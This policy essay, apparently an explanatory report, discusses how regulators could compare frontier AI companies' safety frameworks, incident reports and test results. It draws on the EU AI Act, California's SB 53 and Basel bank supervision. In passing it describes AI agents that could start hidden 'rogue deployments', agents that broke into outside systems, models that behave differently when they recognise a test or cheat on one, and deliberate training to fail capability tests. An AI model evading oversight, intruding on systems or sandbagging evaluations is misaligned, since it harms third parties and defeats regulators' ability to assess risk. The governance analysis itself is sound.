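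The answers allowed some direct comparisons. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. This doesn't show that OpenAI is less careful than the others, because they may do the same without saying so. But a regulator that could require answers would have learned whether each company finished external testing before or after broad internal use.

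The G7 countries set up a voluntary arrangement of this kind, the Hiroshima AI Process, through which companies report on their governance and risk management. The institute describes the OECD's September 2025 synthesis of these reports as one of the first policy-grounded comparisons of companies' practices. Common questions make it easier to find two companies' answers on the same subject, but the companies may still use different thresholds and tests. The index uses the G7 process only to record whether a company has submitted a report.

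### Documents and practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good internal procedures and a short public framework can score lower than a careless company that writes well. Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74%, for nearly three pages of detail that included its encryption standards. Its security may well be good, but the graders could not test it. Their method also doesn't show whether a process is well designed. A company could score well by clearly defining a threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it.

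They mainly reply that they chose criteria for practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. In response to the complaint that detailed promises expose a company to legal liability, they argue that this exposure is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

They also left out system cards and research papers, because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. Counting everything would favour larger companies too, since they publish more.

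The reply is convincing if the purpose is to judge whether the public can hold a company to account, but much less so if it is to find the safest company. For example, Mistral got an F for safety frameworks because it hasn't published one. But it has signed the EU code, so the AI Office may receive a framework that the public never sees. In that case, the grade would fairly describe what the public can see but might not fairly describe what Mistral does.

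Comparing written commitments can also overrate a company. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The graders note that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. SB 53's penalties, by contrast, encourage vaguer promises. If companies respond to both pressures, changes in their scores may reflect legal advice as much as safety.

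The index partly addresses the problem by including incidents and benchmark results, but the institute says it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

### Has anyone compared levels of risk?

Neither SaferAI's scores nor the index's grades estimate how much danger a company's models pose. A company with a poor framework could present less risk than one with an excellent framework if its models are too weak to do much harm. For example, Cohere, which scored lowest in SaferAI's study, may present less risk than Anthropic, which scored highest.

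The nearest attempt is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of one kind of risk, that from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, so it didn't have to rely as heavily on published documents. But the summary gives one conclusion for the companies together and doesn't rank them.

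*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. These estimates make it possible to rank the models' safeguards, but not the harm that could follow once those safeguards fail.

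Suppose it costs €10,000 to break the safeguards on a model from one invented developer, Alder, and €1,000 to break those on a model from another, Birch. Birch's safeguards are weaker, but Alder's model may still be more dangerous if it can guide a novice through a whole attack and Birch's can only repeat what is in textbooks. An official would need to know what each model can do without its safeguards, which AISI and SecureBio have measured for some models, and how many people would pay to misuse it, which is much harder to find out.

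## What would make the submissions comparable?

The cheapest proposals would change only how companies write their submissions. The most ambitious would have a public body run the same tests on every company's model, which would remove most of the differences described so far but cost far more.

| Remedy | What it would align | Position in December 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common forms | Headings and basic facts | The EU has one for serious incidents | Companies may answer only what the form asks |
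| A shared list of dangerous abilities | Risk categories, and the terms in which companies write thresholds | A proposal; European standards are due in August 2027 or later | Years of negotiation |
| The same questions to every company | Facts that the documents leave out | The AI Office has had the power since August 2026 and has used it | Officials' time, and possibly companies' candour |
| The same tests on every model | Measurement | The Commission is building its own test environments | Money, expert staff and access to secrets |

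### Common forms

The Commission has already shown that it can produce a form quickly. It published its template for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, less than four months after the code came out. According to Digital Policy Alert, companies can use the template to show that they meet the AI Act's duty to report such incidents.

Its fields cover what Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires: the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and the root cause. The code gives a company two days to file its first report if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

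These rules let an official compare two final reports field by field, but they help less with counting incidents. In July 2026, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three organisations after a testing partner misconfigured its environment. Anthropic had three incidents and OpenAI one if each victim counts as an incident, but they had one each if incidents are counted by cause.

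A form could settle this by defining what counts as one incident, but it can't capture incidents that a company hasn't noticed. According to ECO, the Commission still had to follow up on the two companies' reports with questions on 6 November, including which models had behaved this way.

The quarterly summaries that large developers send Cal OES about their in-house use of models need a form more urgently, because SB 53 says almost nothing about their contents. A 2026 guide to risk reports on developers' internal use of models offers a common structure, but no law obliges a company to follow it. Cal OES could build a similar structure into the mechanism through which it receives the summaries. A useful form could fit on one page:

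- which models the company uses in-house, and since when
- what they do, and which systems they can change without a person's approval
- how many employees have access
- how the company monitors the models, and what share of their activity it checks
- what the monitoring has found since the last summary

Suppose Alder and Birch both write that their internal use "presents no material catastrophic risk". With the form, Cal OES might learn that Alder's models only answer employees' questions, while Birch's write and run code on the servers that train the next model. Both conclusions could still be correct, but officials would know to contact Birch first.

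The Commission has also tried to standardise vocabulary without issuing a form. Its October 2026 report on Commitment 8 of the code distinguishes four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Commission based this advice on the code's wording and purpose and on practice in other safety-critical industries. If companies adopted these terms, an official could find the person in charge of cyber risk at each one. The Commission could do the same for Model Reports by publishing an optional cover sheet on which companies would list each tier, its definition, the tests behind it, and whether they assigned it on evidence or as a precaution.

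Companies could complete a cover sheet like that with little effort, since they already have the information. The greater danger is that they would treat filling in the boxes as all that is required and cut the accompanying explanation. The sheet would also leave every difference in thresholds and tests in place, though in a more convenient layout.

### A shared list of dangerous abilities

Matteo Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025) argues that safety frameworks should track "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model would need before it could cause a disaster. National or international standards bodies would draw up one list of these skills, and every company's framework would refer to it. Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could first seek agreement among developers. He also wants companies to write safety cases at set points in a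 model's development.

The list would help with thresholds as well as categories. Suppose a standards body divides an attack on a company network into four skills: finding an unknown flaw, writing code to exploit it, moving from one machine to the next, and staying hidden. Alder's High level requires the first two skills, Birch's all four, and Cedar's the last two. An official could then see that Birch's threshold is the highest, because any model that reaches it also reaches the other two. Alder's and Cedar's can't be ranked, because a model could reach either one without the other. At present, an official would have three differently worded definitions and might not be able to tell how the thresholds compare.

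These four skills don't fully determine whether a model can carry out an attack, though. A model may have all four but fail to combine them over a long attack, or lack one and find another way in. The standard would also have to say how well a model must perform each skill, which would reopen the argument over "significant" and "meaningful" for each one.

No standard of this kind exists yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a way to demonstrate compliance until European standards arrive, in August 2027 or later. A European standard would carry more legal weight than the code, because under the AI Act a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The best-known international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, and a company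 can be certified under it without defining any dangerous capabilities.

California might benefit without changing its law, because SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they approach national and international standards. Once a standard list existed, these developers would have to address it in their frameworks, even if only to explain why they weren't using it.

In September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. If each signatory writes its own minimum, the auditors will have to check each company against a different standard, as Illinois's auditors are likely to have to do.

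### The same questions for every company

A regulator can ask every company the same questions without waiting for a standard. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider must keep, and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. This power covers all providers of general-purpose models, including those that never signed the code. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

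The AI Office first used the power in late August 2026. According to Mondaq, it sent two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives the same figure for both sets combined, so we can't assume that 30 companies answered the safety questions.

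The Commission hasn't published a full list of recipients. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic and mentions several Chinese firms. Some providers received nothing. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen explained that officials had already held close dialogue with certain developers. This saves cooperative companies some paperwork but makes comparison harder, because the Office may know about one company's monitoring from a formal written answer, backed by the threat of fines, and about another's from a conversation.

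The Office can get answers quickly. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic its questions about incidents on 6 November and had their replies by 24 November, much faster than the six-month cycle for updating Model Reports. KultureGeek, citing Bloomberg, adds that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January.

Because the same office asks the questions and prepares the fines, companies' lawyers will check every sentence and may remove an engineer's honest guess about the next model. Article 91 is therefore best suited to facts that a company can look up, such as whether outside evaluators finished their work before employees began using a model widely.

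Forecasts need a method that exposes individual developers less. On 27 March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce discussed aggregate forecasts. Signatories would answer questions about the four specified risks twice a year, and their answers would be pooled and anonymised before publication.

The forecasts would be comparable if every company answered the same question, rather than forecasting when it will cross its own threshold. Suppose the Taskforce asked when a model will first complete a defined attack on a hospital network without human help, and five companies answered mid-2027, late 2027, early 2028, mid-2028 and 2030. The median is early 2028. If the Taskforce asked again six months later and the median were mid-2027, the Office would know that developers expect this capability about half a year sooner than they did before.

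Pooling protects companies that answer frankly, but it also hides which of them expects to get there first. An official could therefore use the forecasts to follow the industry's direction but not to rank companies. The anonymity is also weak, because so few companies take part that each one, knowing its own answer, can guess at some of the others.

It is unclear whether signatories have answered a first round. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* covers the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, and doesn't mention the forecasts. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office's account of the meeting, published on 3 August, sets strict evidence and procedural requirements for marginal-risk clauses. If the Office asked every company that relies on such a clause for the same evidence, it could at least compare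 the exceptions.

### What bank supervisors found

Even if companies answered the same questions on the same forms, each would still measure risk in its own way. Bank supervisors used this arrangement for years and eventually checked how well it worked.

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Supervisors look at the ratio of capital to "risk-weighted" assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. The Basel Committee, where national supervisors agree on common rules, decided in 2004 to let large banks calculate many of these weights with their own statistical models. Every bank reported the same kind of ratio, and investors compared them.

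Suppose two banks hold the same €100 billion of loans and have €5 billion of capital each. The first bank's model gives the loans an average risk weight of 50%, so its capital ratio is 10% (5 ÷ 50). The second bank's model gives them 40%, so its ratio is 12.5% (5 ÷ 40). The second bank looks safer, although their loans and capital are identical.

In 2013, the Committee published the results of exercises in which banks ran their own models on identical hypothetical portfolios. For one diversified trading portfolio, the capital requirement calculated by banks' models ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. A second exercise, with 32 banks, covered loans to governments, banks and large companies. The banks' models mostly ranked borrowers in a similar order of risk but produced different estimates of how risky they were. The Committee estimated that these differences could move the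 reported capital ratio of a bank with a true ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although most banks fell within one point.

The Committee also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' risk weights for loans came from real differences in what they held. Comparing the published ratios was therefore informative, but nobody could tell how much of the gap between two banks reflected real differences until both had calculated weights for the same portfolio.

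The rules that the Committee agreed in December 2017 restricted banks' own models but didn't abolish them. Banks could no longer use their own models for some kinds of asset, and elsewhere the rules set minimum values for some inputs. The Committee also set an "output floor", under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gave the loans in the example a weight of 60%, the floor would be 43.5%. The second bank's ratio would drop to about 11.5% (5 ÷ 43.5) while the first bank's stayed at 10%, so the false gap between them would narrow but not close.

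EU law now requires banks that use their own models to run them on common benchmark portfolios at least once a year, and supervisors look into the outliers.

The Committee took more than four years to get from the first exercise to the final rules, and it gave banks until 2028 to meet the full floor.

### The same exercise for AI

The Basel exercises gave different banks the same hypothetical portfolio, so they compared how the banks measured risk. The equivalent for AI would be to give every developer the same model, with its safeguards removed, and ask each to assess it and assign it a level under its own framework. A common AI test would not be equivalent, because it would not compare the developers' own methods of assessment.

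Suppose a regulator picks three downloadable models, R1, R2 and R3, in rising order of ability, and asks Alder and Birch to rate them. Alder judges that R2 and R3 reach its High level for cyber offence. Birch judges that only R3 reaches its High level. The regulator then knows that Alder's threshold lies between R1 and R2, and Birch's between R2 and R3. If both companies later report that their newest models are just short of High, Birch's is probably the more dangerous of the two. The regulator can work this out without a common threshold or a common test, and neither company has to reveal its best model.

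The exercise would also expose weak testing. If four companies got R3 to break into a practice network and Cedar didn't, Cedar's good results for its own models would be worth rechecking.

The main limit of using a downloadable model as a shared reference is that downloadable models usually trail the most capable ones. If no downloadable model had reached companies' highest thresholds, testing one could not show where those thresholds lie. Developers would also spend weeks of their testers' time on someone else's model, which they would know less well than their own.

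The other approach is for a public body to test each company's newest model itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute does by agreement with developers. In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model without the developer's agreement, either when the company's answers under Article 91 are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The second ground doesn't require suspicion that the company broke a rule.

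Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the access that the Commission can demand may include the model's weights and source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company must ensure that no technical constraint materially hinders the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds and require the company to switch off logging, which would otherwise show the company what officials had asked.

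These details address several causes of incomparable scores. An evaluator with employee-level access can test a version without safeguards, use the same harness for all companies and keep the full record of every attempt. Speed matters because reliable tests are large. Distinguishing two leading models' performance on a network attack could take about 50 attempts with each, at up to 100 million tokens an attempt. That is up to 5 billion tokens per model, which would cost about €25,000 at an assumed price of €5 per million. The computing would cost much less than the specialists needed to design the tests, run them and read the results.

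The AI Office is still building this capacity. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is working on its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. According to the European Commission, the Office has also put out a tender for technical help that includes evaluating AI agents. The Office has some experience of common testing. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes in which the Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests on agents.

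Outside evaluators could help make submissions comparable. In July 2026 the Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and experts from 19 organisations commented on it, the European Commission reports. An official could use common scores to check whether two companies had hired equally competent and independent testers, but not whether the testers had used the same method. In November, the Office invited experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with employee-like access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* sets the workshop for January 2027 and includes draft questions about what the evaluators may publish and on what grounds a company may redact or delay it. An evaluator who had worked inside several companies could compare them better than almost anyone,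 so the answers to those questions will determine how much of that knowledge evaluators can share.

The comparison with banks fails in some important ways. Loans go bad every year and trading desks make or lose money daily, so supervisors can check a bank's model against what happened. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that way. Bank supervisors could also use a standard formula to set the floor, but AI has no accepted formula for danger. Finally, some AI models show signs of recognising tests and so may behave differently during them, which isn't a problem with loans. Officials could therefore use a common AI test to compare two models on the same tasks, but with no guarantee that the tasks reflect the harm.

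### The case for leaving developers free

Developers have serious reasons for resisting a common format, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supports some of them. In its recital on innovation, signatories recognise that the most effective ways to make these models safe are still being worked out, and that the code should therefore encourage them to advance the state of the art. They also recognise that if a company can show equal or better safety by more efficient means, its method deserves consideration for wider adoption.

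**The science is unsettled.** METR got three very different time horizons for one model, depending on how it counted the model's cheating. If experts can't agree on how to score a test, a rule that picks one method will make the results look more certain than they are, and officials may worry less about a model because its score under the approved method is low. A company that has found a better test would have to spend its best people's time on a worse one.

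This is a good argument against replacing companies' own tests, but a weaker one against adding a few common tests, which is roughly what bank supervisors did. People also learn less from varied tests when they can't compare the results. If Alder and Birch each claim to have the better way of drawing out a model's abilities, the quickest way to find out who is right is to have both try their methods on the same model.

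**A fixed scale encourages companies to game it.** Banks learned which assets carried low risk weights and bought more of them. In the euro area, rules that gave member states' bonds a weight of zero encouraged banks to buy large amounts of government debt, including Greek debt that turned out to be far from safe. AI developers would be tempted to score low on tests of dangerous abilities. A developer could lower its model's score, with hardly any reduction in danger, by training the model to fail the 300 questions on the official biology test while leaving most of the related knowledge in place.

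Companies could tune their models to pass shared tests. To guard against this, the questions can be kept secret and replaced regularly, and someone other than the developer can run them on a version of the model without safeguards. These measures work for tests that a public body controls, but much less well for a standard that companies apply to themselves. However, companies can already tune their models to their own tests, and they also set the thresholds.

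Early standards lock in poor methods. The Basel rules of 2004 relied heavily on banks' own models, and supervisors didn't finish correcting that choice until 2017. AI tests become outdated within months, so a standard that committees began drafting in 2025 and published in late 2027 could require companies to report scores on tests that every model passes. Anthropic has made a similar argument against a prescriptive federal law.

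Some parts of a submission go out of date much more slowly than the tests do. A baseline year, a definition of "novice", a rule for counting incidents and a list of facts to report about each test could all stay the same while the tests changed. Legislators can leave these to an agency rather than put them in the statute, since an agency can revise a template in weeks.

The argument is also a weak objection to the AI Office choosing its own tests for each round, as long as the office retests a few older models each time so that results can be compared across rounds.

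**Detailed submissions can leak secrets or help attackers.** A full submission could include details of weapons tests and records of how a company got past its own safeguards, which would help attackers do the same. Uniform reports increase the risk by putting every company's information in one place and one format. A published ranking would also show criminals which model to try first.

The implementing regulation partly addresses this concern. Experts who evaluate models for the Commission must commit to confidentiality, and the Commission must examine their security arrangements before it appoints them. Regulators can also publish conclusions without the supporting material. The Basel Committee published the spread of its results without naming the banks. Anonymity would protect an AI company less, because a reader can often guess which of five firms is the outlier.

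If the AI Office compares companies confidentially, a company it ranks unfairly can't easily prove the mistake in public. The Office would also become an attractive target for spies, since it could hold test records, and perhaps model weights, from several competitors. Having evaluators work on the companies' premises would reduce that risk, but each company would then control the environment in which officials tested its model.
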